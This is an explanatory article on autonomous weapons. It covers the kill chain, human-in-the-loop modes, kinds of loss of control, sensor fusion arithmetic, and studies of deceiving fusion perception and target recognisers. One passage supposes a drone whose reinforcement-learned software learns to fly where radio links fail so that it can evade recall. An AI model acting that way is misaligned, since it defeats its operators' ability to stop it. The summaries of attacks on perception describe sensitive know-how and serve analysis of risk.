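# Autonomous weapons that use sensor fusion and AI to outmanoeuvre opponents, and the risk of losing human control of them

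## What an autonomous weapon is, and what losing control of it can mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most of those now in the news are drones, but ground robots, uncrewed boats and some guns and missiles also fit this description. States have never agreed on a single legal definition, but two of the best-known ones share this core. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that binds the American armed forces, applies the term to any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses almost the same definition and adds that the user therefore does not choose, or even know,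 which target the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

A soldier who launches an autonomous weapon chooses a description of what to attack, and usually an area and a length of time, rather than a specific target such as a tank she can see. Within those limits, the weapon attacks whatever matches the description, which the Red Cross calls a *target profile*. The profile can include shape, heat, radar signature, speed, or anything else a sensor can measure.

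Target profiles are older than AI. Since the 1970s warships have carried close-in guns, such as the American Phalanx, that find and shoot down incoming missiles by radar. Suppose the crew sets such a gun to fire at anything that is closing on the ship, faster than 200 metres per second and nearer than two kilometres. That profile amounts to three comparisons with three numbers. A friendly jet that comes in low and fast passes all of them. A land mine has a simpler profile still. If it explodes under any load above 150 kilograms, a tank sets it off and so does a loaded farm cart. The cart is a *false match*: an object that fits the profile but is not a lawful or intended target. AI allows much richer profiles, because a trained model can compare a camera image with what it learned from thousands of others, but the logic is the mine's. (The Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive by a separate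 clause. The wording of its definition would fit them fairly well.)

The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons includes "operator-supervised" ones, which a person can override, so the ship's gun still counts as autonomous when a sailor is watching the screen.

### One attack, step by step

Military writers call the sequence of steps in an attack the *kill chain*. They divide it in different ways, but six steps are enough here. To destroy a rocket launcher somewhere in a valley, people or machines have to search the valley, detect an object that stands out from the background, identify it as a launcher and not a lorry, decide to attack it now given who is nearby, strike it, and assess what the strike hit. In three kinds of drone, people and machines divide these steps as follows.

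| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Fully autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Pilot, by video | Pilot, by video | Software, in an area people set before launch |
| Detect | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software that highlights objects | Software |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot | Software, by comparison with the target profile |
| Decide | Pilot or commander | Pilot marks one object | Software; people chose only the profile and the limits |
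| Strike | Pilot steers to impact | Software steers the last stretch | Software |
| Assess | People, often through a second drone's camera | People, often through a second drone's camera | Software, people with another sensor, or nobody |

*Terminal guidance* automates only the last stretch of flight, when the weapon steers itself onto a target that a person has already chosen. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself in its attack. These could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. A fully autonomous drone also identifies the target and decides whether to attack, and at those steps a person would have asked whether the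 object was a launcher and whether there was a family next to it.

Machines took over these steps gradually. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the process back to SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s. SAGE combined reports from many radars into tracks of aircraft and showed its operators which defences were in range; the operators then gave the order to fire. The steps can also be spread across several machines. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone delivers the explosive.

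The distinction between the table's last two columns is the difficult one. The Pentagon calls a weapon *semi-autonomous* if it engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons made the same distinction on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript, separating a formation that the attackers themselves identified from a class of objects within which the system picks its targets.

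It can be hard to tell whether a person has selected a target. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have since scattered to find cover. If the drones now search for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a person selected those tanks. Homing missiles that lock on after launch raise a similar problem. The Pentagon classes them as semi-autonomous when crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The seeker works the same way whatever is in front of it, so a crew that fires the same missile into a wider and busier area, with no particular target in mind, has in effect used an autonomous weapon.

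### In, on and out of the loop

A person's role in an attack is usually described by their relation to the *loop*, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in the attack. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person approves the target. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can call it off. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. If the operator hesitates or is absent, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, but one with a human on the loop does.

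Supervision therefore depends on time. Under the Pentagon's definition, the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the example of the ship's gun, suppose the radar picks up an object at 6 kilometres and the gun opens fire at 1.5. The sailor can object while the object covers the 4.5 kilometres in between, which takes 15 seconds at 300 metres per second and 5 seconds at 900. A trained sailor may recognise a friendly jet and hold fire in 15 seconds, but in 5 he has barely read the screen. He therefore can't effectively supervise the gun against the faster object, even though he has the same switch.

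One weapon can pass through all three arrangements in a single flight. Suppose a drone takes off with a human in the loop. Over the battlefield, targets appear too quickly for the operator to approve each one, so she switches to a mode in which the drone attacks unless she objects within ten seconds. She is now on the loop. Then jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone flies home, circles or carries on, depending on a setting chosen before take-off. If it was set to carry on, the operator is now out of the loop, although nobody decided during the flight to remove her. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the earlier version of the directive, ruled this out for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft by requiring them to be designed so that they would not pick new targets after losing contact.

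A weapon can be called autonomous because of what it can do or because of how its users run it. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene in a mission that the drone could complete alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator in fact makes the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because its users choose to let it act by itself. The chair of the UN group took the opposite view in the September session, saying that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair's test looks safer for writing rules, because people can quickly change the mode a weapon runs in. But working out who decided on a particular attack requires knowing which mode was in use.

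At the end of 2026, most autonomous weapons in service are defensive and supervised by a person: ships' guns, missile defences, and systems on tanks that shoot down incoming rockets. Most armed drones still need a person to choose the target and typically take over for terminal guidance. One older exception is Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, which finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. According to Just Security, it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Reports of fully autonomous attacks by newer drones are few and contested. They include a 2021 UN report on the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya, where the manufacturer disputes that the drone acted alone, and several accounts from the war in Ukraine. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, and of no official denial.

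### Three ways to lose control

"Loss of control" of these weapons can mean three different things, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

Losing control can mean an *unintended engagement*, an attack on a person or object that the users did not mean to attack. Suppose a drone is sent to destroy self-propelled guns, and its target profile consists of tracks, a hot engine and a long tube. An excavator with its arm stretched out matches the profile, so the drone hits it and kills the driver. The radio works throughout, and an abort order would stop the drone at once, but the crew do not send one because they do not know anything is wrong. If the drone hit one of the crew's own tanks by the same mistake, that would also be an unintended engagement.

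It can also mean that people can no longer stop the weapon. For example, two armies might agree on a ceasefire from noon. At 11.40 a unit in one army, which has not yet heard about the ceasefire, launches six drones that can fly for an hour. Jamming begins at 11.50, so the recall order sent at 11.55 reaches none of them. At 12.20 one of the drones destroys an enemy tank. The drone identified its target correctly, and the commander would have wanted the strike before the ceasefire. Better recognition software would not have prevented this strike, just as a better radio would not have saved the excavator driver.

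The last meaning of losing control is that a weapon acts against its operators. Suppose engineers train a drone's software by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score, and award points for every target destroyed. A recall order in the simulator ends the flight, so the drone can't earn any more points. Over many thousands of runs, the software settles on routes where hills block the radio, because flights along those routes score higher, even though nobody programmed it to do this. In the field, the drone keeps losing contact, and its crew may attribute this to unlucky terrain. An enemy could also turn a weapon against its owners by taking over the radio link, whatever the software had learned. The Pentagon's 2012 directive listed that danger separately from unintended engagements, as "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties".

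*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. According to the paper, this requires, among other things, a working cycle of sensing, decision and intervention, and parts whose own goals agree with the goals of the whole. Applying this account to the crew rather than the drone helps explain why these failures need different remedies. With the excavator, the crew's sensing failed, since they did not know what the drone was about to hit. After the ceasefire, they knew and had decided, but could not intervene. With the drone that avoids recall, one part of the system was in effect pursuing a goal of its own. The paper also stresses that control comes in degrees and at different levels, so a crew can lose control of a drone while the general keeps control of the battle.

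### Active and passive loss

Researchers who study AI in general divide loss of control differently, by how it happens. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separates *active* loss of control, in which a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, from *passive* loss, in which people hand important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. The drone that avoids recall is a case of active loss. An example of passive loss would be an operator who has approved 300 of her software's recommendations in a row without finding a mistake, and approves the 301st without looking. The software has not resisted her, and she is still formally in the loop and could refuse the next target.

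*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on active loss, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable. That priority makes sense for software that might spread or entrench itself, but less clearly for weapons, where an inattentive operator can do harm on every flight.

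These terms need some care when applied to drones. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a review of existing definitions, found none in AI research that policymakers could readily use, and no definite answer in defence, aviation or nuclear safety either. The Bengio report refers to general-purpose systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A drone with an hour's battery stays out of control only until it lands or crashes, though people may be dead by then.

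The ceasefire drones fit neither the active nor the passive case, because an enemy jammer cut the crew's link to them. The software did nothing to undermine the crew, and the crew never stopped trying to control the drones. An older idea from safety engineering fits them better. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats control as lost whenever a system leaves the limits that keep it safe, and notes that this can happen while every component works as intended. At 12.20 the limit was the ceasefire, and nothing on board the drones could detect that it had begun.

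## How several sensors are combined into one estimate

No single sensor measures everything a target profile can include. A camera image can show that an object has tracks and a long tube, but it doesn't directly show the object's distance. A radar measures the distance but shows very little of the shape. Many weapons therefore carry several sensors, and *sensor fusion* combines their data into one estimate of what is there and where it is. In a fully autonomous drone, the later steps of the attack rely only on this estimate, without a pilot who may notice that something looks odd, so an error in it directly affects the choice of target.

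### What each sensor measures

The Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive sensors, which measure energy from their surroundings, from active sensors, which send out energy and measure what comes back.

| Sensor | Kind | What it measures | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Passive | Visible light: shape, colour, texture, exact direction | Darkness, glare, fog, smoke |
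| Infrared camera | Passive | Heat that surfaces give off | Objects as warm as their background; heavy rain, thick fog |
| Radar | Active | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | Coarse outlines; echoes from ground and buildings; jamming |
| Lidar | Active | Distance to many points, from laser pulses, which together trace a shape | Fog, dust, smoke; too few points on distant objects |
| Microphones | Passive | Sound and the direction it comes from | Wind; the noise of the drone's own rotors |
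| Radio receiver | Passive | Transmissions and the direction they come from | Targets that transmit nothing |

Combining sensors helps because their weaknesses mostly differ. For example, cameras give detailed images but do badly in low light, while radar works in fog and rain but gives a coarser picture, according to *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on the sensing of self-driving cars (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026). Sensors can also measure different parts of an object's position. A radar that measures direction to within 2 degrees can be off by 35 metres to either side at one kilometre. A camera can narrow that to about a metre, while the radar supplies the distance.

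Sound and radio signals are of limited help. Sound takes almost three seconds to travel a kilometre, so a lorry a kilometre away moving at 15 metres per second has travelled about 45 metres by the time its engine noise arrives. A radio receiver can find a transmitter from far away, which is how the Harpy finds enemy radars, but it cannot detect people standing beside the antenna. Emissions from active sensors can also give the drone away, so a crew may prefer to leave the radar off, and the drone then attacks with fewer sensors than its data sheet lists.

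Every sensor reading contains some error, and the kind of error matters as much as its size. Random errors vary from reading to reading, so averaging shrinks them. If a hundred readings are each off by about 10 metres, their average is off by about 1 metre. Systematic errors, such as those from a bent bracket or a clock that runs fast, push every reading the same way, so averaging does not remove them. Engineers can often tell the two apart in the laboratory, but Gammelli and colleagues warn that the distinction is less clear on a moving robot, because its surroundings keep changing and its own movement affects its sensors.

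### Raw data, features or decisions

Software can merge the sensors' data at an early, middle or late stage of processing.

*Early fusion* merges raw data. The software might match each laser point to the pixel that shows the same spot, giving that pixel a distance as well as a colour. A single recognition model can then learn from both sensors together. Khan and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computing and very exact knowledge of the sensors' relative positions and angles.

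*Mid-level fusion* merges features, which can be edges, warm patches, or lists of numbers computed by a trained model. Software extracts the features from each sensor's data separately, then places them all on a common map, often a view from above. Another model searches the map for objects.

*Late fusion* merges the decisions made by each sensor's software. The camera's software reports a lorry, the radar's software reports a moving object in nearly the same place, and a rule or another model decides whether they are the same object. Faint signs get lost because each sensor's software has already discarded whatever it was unsure of. But Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, observe that fusion by fixed rules is easier to debug than fusion by a neural network, and that engineers can write safety limits directly into it. After a wrong attack, investigators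 could also see what each sensor had reported.

The rule for disagreements has large effects. Suppose a camera and an infrared sensor each miss 10 percent of rocket launchers, and each mistake 5 percent of farm vehicles for launchers. If the drone accepts a target only when both sensors report a launcher, it accepts 0.25 percent of the farm vehicles (5 percent of 5 percent) but misses 19 percent of the launchers. If one report is enough, it misses only 1 percent of the launchers and accepts almost 10 percent of the farm vehicles. Somebody has to choose between these rules long before the flight, and the choice is a judgement about whom to endanger, even if it looks like a technical setting. (What share of the accepted objects really are launchers is a separate question, because it depends on how common launchers are.)

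Both calculations multiply the two error rates, which is only correct if the sensors make their mistakes independently of each other.

### Following a moving object

To attack a moving target, the software has to combine measurements over time as well as across sensors. The standard method is the *Kalman filter*, which engineers have used since the 1960s. For each quantity, it keeps a best estimate and a *standard deviation*, the typical size of the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time, and within two standard deviations about 95% of the time. The filter repeats a cycle of four steps.

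**Predict.** Suppose a drone is tracking a lorry by radar. Two seconds ago, the radar track put the lorry 980 metres away, with a standard deviation of 16 metres, and driving away at 10 metres per second. The software moves the estimate forward to 1,000 metres. The estimate also becomes less certain because the driver may have braked or sped up, which adds an error with a standard deviation of, say, 12 metres. If the errors are independent, their *variances* (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to 16² + 12² = 400, so the new standard deviation is √400 = 20 metres.

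**Match.** The camera then detects an object at 1,030 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The software must check whether this is the same lorry. If it is, the gap between the two figures should typically be about √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 metres. Engineers set a limit, called a *gate*, at perhaps three times the typical gap, which is 67 metres here. The actual gap is 30 metres, or 1.3 times the typical gap, so the software accepts the match. It would have ignored an object at 1,100 metres or started a new track for it.

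**Weigh.** How far should the estimate move towards the camera's reading? The filter computes a number between 0 and 1, the *gain*, from the variance of the prediction (P) and the variance of the measurement (R):

gain = P / (P + R) = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

An uncertain prediction or an exact measurement makes the gain large.

**Update.** The software moves the estimate by that fraction of the gap and reduces the variance:

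new estimate = 1,000 + 0.8 × (1,030 − 1,000) = 1,024 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80, a standard deviation of 8.9 metres

The result equals an average that weights each sensor in inverse proportion to its variance. The camera has a quarter of the radar's variance, so it gets four times the weight. (These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. Real radars usually measure distance better than cameras.) Adding the much less accurate radar still reduces the typical error from the camera's 10 metres to 8.9. If the errors are independent, even a poor second sensor improves the estimate a little.

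A real tracker follows position and speed in three dimensions, so it uses tables of numbers instead of these single numbers, but the steps are the same. The typical quadcopter that Gammelli and colleagues describe looks for objects about 30 times a second and corrects its flight about 200 times a second. When the lorry drives behind a wood, the measurements stop and only the prediction step continues. The estimated position keeps moving along the road at 10 metres per second, even if the driver has stopped or turned off, and becomes less certain with each cycle. A weapon that strikes during this gap is aimed at where the tracker predicts the lorry to be.

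### When the sensors share an error

The figure of 8.9 metres is correct only if the two errors are independent. If one fault causes both, so that the camera reads 10 metres too far whenever the radar reads 20 metres too far, the errors cannot cancel out. The software still gives the radar a weight of 0.2 and the camera 0.8, so the combined error is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 metres, which is worse than the camera's error alone. The system still reports a standard deviation of 8.9 metres, because the formula has no term for a shared cause.

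Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but a much weaker correlation can still make the drone locate the lorry less accurately than it would with the camera alone. If the correlation between the errors is *r* (0 for independent errors, 1 for perfectly correlated ones), the true variance of the fused estimate in this example is 80 + 64*r*. This exceeds the camera's own variance of 100 when *r* is above about 0.31.

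The false precision can determine whether a drone attacks. To protect people in nearby houses, commanders might allow a strike only when the standard deviation is below 10 metres. A drone that calculates 8.9 metres would then attack, although the correct figure of 12 metres would have prevented the strike.

The gate does not catch this fault either, since it only rejects sensors that disagree too much. With perfectly correlated errors, the two readings typically differ by 10 metres, not the expected 22.4, so they look unusually trustworthy. An engineer who checks the records of many flights could notice that the sensors agree too well. Gammelli and colleagues recommend comparing the expected and actual gaps in this way, and they treat a lasting mismatch as a sign of an overlooked correlation, a timing error or a wrong assumption about noise.

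*Covariance intersection* is a cautious way to combine estimates when nobody knows how strongly their errors are correlated. Its stated precision is never higher than the worst possible correlation would justify. In the example, it returns the camera's reading, 1,030 metres with a standard deviation of 10, and gives the radar no weight. It is more useful when the estimates have different strengths, such as one that is good on distance and another that is good on direction. However, it loses some precision whenever the errors are independent.

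### Misalignment, wrong matches and repeated reports

The software needs an accurate record of where each sensor points before it can combine their data. If the camera is one degree off its recorded angle, an object one kilometre away appears 17 metres to the side. The drone may then count one lorry as two, or match the camera's image of one vehicle to the radar track of its neighbour. Aligning the sensors once in the factory is not enough, because heat, wear and even software updates shift them over time. The textbook suggests either enlarging the stated uncertainty to allow for misalignment or having the filter estimate the misalignment as another unknown. The second method lets the drone correct itself in flight, provided that it detects enough objects with both sensors.

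Late data have a similar effect. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a radar reading taken at 1.000 seconds reaches the filter at 1.030 seconds. If the software treats the reading as current, it places the object where it was 30 milliseconds earlier. The resulting error is 30 centimetres for a lorry moving at 10 metres per second, which hardly matters, but 9 metres for a missile moving at 300 metres per second. The usual solution is to keep a short history, insert the late reading at the time it was taken, and recompute everything after it.

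Matching a measurement to the wrong object does more damage, because the mistake can last. Suppose a drone has identified a military lorry and is following it along a road. A bus comes the other way, and for a second both vehicles are inside the gate. The software assigns a measurement of the bus to the lorry's track. The track now follows the bus but keeps the label "military lorry". Every later measurement fits, because the bus is where the track puts it. Unless the drone identifies the object again before striking, it will hit the bus. This would be an unintended engagement, even though the recognition software identified the lorry correctly.

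New errors arise when weapons share what they detect, as drones in a swarm do. Forsling (2023), in *Track Fusion Design in Decentralized Target Tracking*, explains that different observers' estimates of the same target are correlated, partly because of the target's own unpredictable movement. If every drone's software predicts that a lorry will drive straight on and it turns instead, all the predictions are wrong in the same direction. Ten drones' estimates therefore provide less information than ten independent estimates would.

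A drone's own estimate can also come back to it through other drones. Suppose drone A locates a lorry with a standard deviation of 10 metres and sends the estimate to drone B, which hasn't seen the lorry. B passes the estimate on, and copies return to A by three different routes. If A's software treats these copies as new observations, it counts one observation four times, and the reported standard deviation falls from 10 metres to 5. Engineers call this *double counting*. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023) gives the correct rule, which is to remove the information that two observers have in common when they merge their estimates. In a large or changing network, however, the observers often don't know what information they have in common.

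Double counting also makes the error harder to correct. Suppose that A's camera, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, now detects the lorry 40 metres from the estimate. If the estimate has its correct standard deviation of 10 metres, the typical gap between the two is 14.1 metres. The new reading is 2.8 times that, which is within a gate of three, so the software accepts it and moves the estimate halfway towards it. If double counting has reduced the stated standard deviation to 5 metres, the typical gap is 11.2 metres. The reading is then 3.6 times that, and the software rejects it even though it is a good measurement.

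A single outside cause can mislead all the sensors at once, even if each works perfectly. Smoke, for example, hides people from both a camera and lidar. If the software treats the two empty readings as independent evidence that nobody is there, it will be too confident in that conclusion. Jammed satellite navigation can also mislead every sensor. If a drone's estimate of its own position is 50 metres too far east, all its sensors will agree in placing a lorry 50 metres too far east. A lorry outside the permitted area can then appear to be inside it. Decoy makers try to cause this problem deliberately, by getting several sensors to agree on something false.

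### Tests with deliberate deception

Most of the published evidence on whether sensor fusion still works when someone deceives the sensors comes from self-driving cars. Their designers long assumed that an attacker might deceive the camera or the lidar but was unlikely to deceive both at once, so at least one sensor would always be right.

In 2021 Cao and colleagues tested that argument on the camera-and-lidar fusion in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. They tried three types of object, each in 100 recorded street scenes, and the systems failed to detect the objects in more than 90 percent of trials. When they placed a physical copy in front of a car-mounted lidar, the lidar software missed it in 107 of 108 frames. In a simulator, a car running Apollo drove into the object in all 100 runs but never hit an ordinary traffic cone. The researchers assumed an attacker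 with full knowledge of the software, which a real opponent might not have.

Later work weakened that reservation. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that in 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues deceived all eight perception programs they tested, some of which used fusion, without access to the programs' inner workings. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) found that an attacker need not deceive every sensor. Its attack misled camera-and-lidar models through the camera alone, although such models get most of their information about position and shape from the lidar.

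Disturbing the data from one sensor can be enough to degrade the combined estimate. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues disturbed either the camera or the radar data, never both, in five fusion models. Two of the models detect objects and three estimate distances. Under one kind of camera disturbance, one detector's score fell by about 20 percent at the mildest setting and 25 percent at the strongest, and the error of the worst-affected distance model grew almost fivefold. Disturbing the radar had little effect. Deleting 70 percent of the radar points lowered the detectors' scores by less than 3 percent.

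The radar data were intact throughout the camera tests but did not correct the estimate, so the radar result is not reassuring. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' design. The models rely mainly on the camera and commonly keep only radar points that match something the camera has already detected. In practice, these cars had little more than one sensor. A buyer who reads "camera and radar" on a weapon's data sheet can't tell whether its software has the same bias.

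In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) placed simulated pedestrians 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car in ten recorded driving scenes, at five moments in each scene and from four angles. They used two programs to detect the pedestrians, one using the camera alone and the other combining camera and lidar data.

| Program that missed the pedestrian | Ordinary pedestrian | Pedestrian designed to deceive |
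|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 68% |
| Camera and lidar fused | 20% | 96% |
| Both programs at once | 1% | 64% |

For ordinary pedestrians, the assumption that the two programs fail independently holds up well: 5 percent of 20 percent is 1 percent. An engineer who had measured only ordinary failures could reasonably have expected both programs to miss the same person 1 percent of the time, but when someone set out to deceive them, both failed 64 percent of the time. The attackers knew only the programs' outputs, and the same figures deceived a different fusion program in almost 99 percent of trials. For comparison, Li and colleagues report a 44 percent fusion failure rate for the 2021 method, though the two attacks rest on different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

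These results apply to weapons only by analogy. The pedestrians in *Agent-OBJ* were simulated and stood a few metres away, whereas a drone may observe its target from hundreds of metres up, perhaps with infrared and no lidar. Khan and colleagues left drones out of their review because drones use different and sometimes simpler software. Even for cars, they found few studies of attacks on the fusion step itself; most test one sensor at a time.

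Still, there are two reasons to expect weapons to fare worse. First, hardly anyone has a motive to deceive a passing car, while a weapon always has an opponent who will try. Second, more kinds of error are dangerous in a weapon. A car's worst mistake in these tests is to overlook something. A weapon that overlooks a tank fails to attack it, but one that overlooks the people beside the tank may kill them, and one that detects a target where there is none may attack whatever is there. Khan and colleagues produced this last error in a simulation, where false signals to two sensors made the system detect objects that did not exist.

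One defence against deception is to compare the sensors and distrust anything that only one of them detects. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) points out that such checks depend on sensors rarely disagreeing for innocent reasons. But a camera fails in the dark while the lidar beside it still works, so a strict check would discard real objects at night. A more lenient check would let some deceptions through. When the sensors disagree, a car can brake and an attack drone can hold fire. For the drone's users, this usually means only a missed target, so designers can choose a strict check. But if a ship's radar detects an incoming missile that its camera does not, holding fire could let the missile hit the ship.

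## How the weapon recognises and selects a target

After the software locates an object, it must check whether the object fits the target profile. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, calls this step classification because the software assigns the object to a category.

### From an image to a match

An image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A *recogniser* is usually a neural network, a program that multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers until only a few are left, one for each category. Engineers run the network on thousands of labelled images, and a training program keeps adjusting the multipliers so that the correct category gets a higher number. After sensor fusion, the input can also include the object's heat, speed and size.

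Suppose a recogniser has three categories, and its final numbers for an object are 4 for rocket launcher, 2 for lorry and 1 for tractor. A standard formula, the *softmax*, turns them into scores between 0 and 1:

launcher score = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84

The lorry scores 0.11 and the tractor 0.04. The three scores always add up to 1, even if the object is an excavator, which fits none of the categories. Engineers can add a category for everything else, but they have to supply example images for it, and they can't photograph everything a drone might fly over.

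The score becomes a match when it reaches a *threshold*, which somebody sets before the flight. With invented but plausible numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Military vehicles matched | Other vehicles wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.05% |

With a higher threshold, the weapon attacks fewer farm vehicles by mistake but misses more launchers. Reducing both errors requires a better recogniser or better data.

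Engineers usually report a recogniser's *recall*, the share of real targets that it matches, and its *precision*, the share of its matches that are real targets. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a small, fast detector on drone pictures of tanks, artillery, soldiers and other military objects. Depending on the type of image, precision was between 0.62 and 0.75 and recall between 0.56 and 0.67, so at least 25% of the detections were wrong and the detector missed at least 33% of the objects. The "thermal" and "night vision" images were ordinary photographs that the researchers had recoloured, so the figures are a weak guide to performance on real infrared images.

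### Why most matches can be wrong

Precision also depends on how common targets are. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through a valley, and 10 of them are military. With the threshold at 0.5, the recogniser matches 95 percent of the military vehicles, or 9.5 on average, and 2 percent of the other 990, or 19.8. Only about 32 percent of its 29.3 matches are correct. A drone that attacks its first match will hit the wrong vehicle about two times in three, even though its recogniser classifies almost 98 percent of all vehicles correctly.

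In general, if *b* is the share of vehicles that are military, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of false matches among the rest:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves 8 correct matches and 3 false ones, a precision of 73 percent, but the weapon then misses two launchers in ten.

Adding a second sensor can raise precision. If the drone attacks only when both sensors report a match, and the second has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, an average of 9.0 military vehicles and 0.4 others pass. Precision then rises from 32 to about 96 percent. If the second sensor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, precision stays at 32 percent. The real figure is likely to fall between these two, since an excavator with its arm stretched out resembles a gun in infrared as well as in visible light. If the second sensor confirms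 one in five of the first one's false matches, instead of one in fifty, precision is about 70 percent.

The same arithmetic explains why some planners would accept a mediocre recogniser at sea. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson passes on the argument that commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so nearly everything still in it would be hostile. If 900 of 1,000 vessels are hostile, the recogniser from the valley has a precision of 99.8 percent. A fishing crew who missed the warning would still have a 2 percent chance of being falsely matched.

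### New ground, new weather

Error rates are measured in tests and hold only in similar conditions. A difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in is called a *distribution shift*. War produces many such shifts, including new terrain, another season, smoke, damaged vehicles and improvised armour.

A target-recognition system can score well in tests without having learned much about vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested a modern network on a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, which researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. The network identified the type correctly in 99.1 percent of the test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the thin frame of ground that was left. It still got 73.3 percent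 right, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. The ground around the vehicles was similar in the training and test images, so the network could use it to tell the types apart.

Shaya repeated the test on a newer collection of 40 types of civilian vehicle. After training on bare soil and sandstone, the network was right 96.8 percent of the time in those surroundings and 22.8 percent of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Blanking out the background raised accuracy in the unfamiliar scenes to 30.8 percent. The background therefore caused some of the errors, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost, so most of the failure must have other causes. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better.

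Recognition also becomes less accurate when the viewing angle differs from those in the training images. When Shaya tested networks on images taken 15 degrees steeper or shallower than any in their training, average accuracy was 57 percent. At a gap of 45 degrees, it was 26 percent. A drone that circles a vehicle and then dives on it views it from a wide range of angles.

Adding training images from a missing angle for only some vehicle types can make a network worse at recognising the others. At the 45-degree gap, the network recognised 22.4 percent of vehicles when it had no training images of any type from the test angle. When most types had such images and a few did not, accuracy for those few fell to 9.0 percent, and the network misidentified most of them as the types that did. An army will collect more pictures of enemy tanks than of tractors. If the effect carries over to a weapon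 trained on those pictures, each new batch of tank pictures could make it more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank.

Bad weather can cancel most of the benefit of extra training. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, adapted a general image model to 18 types of military vehicle (*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, 2025). Training a new final layer raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 percent. They also covered the pictures with simulated snow, in steps from none to complete cover. Their figures imply that accuracy, averaged over all the steps, was about 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after it. A buyer who tested only in clear weather would have seen a gain of 32 points and not learned how much snow reduces it.

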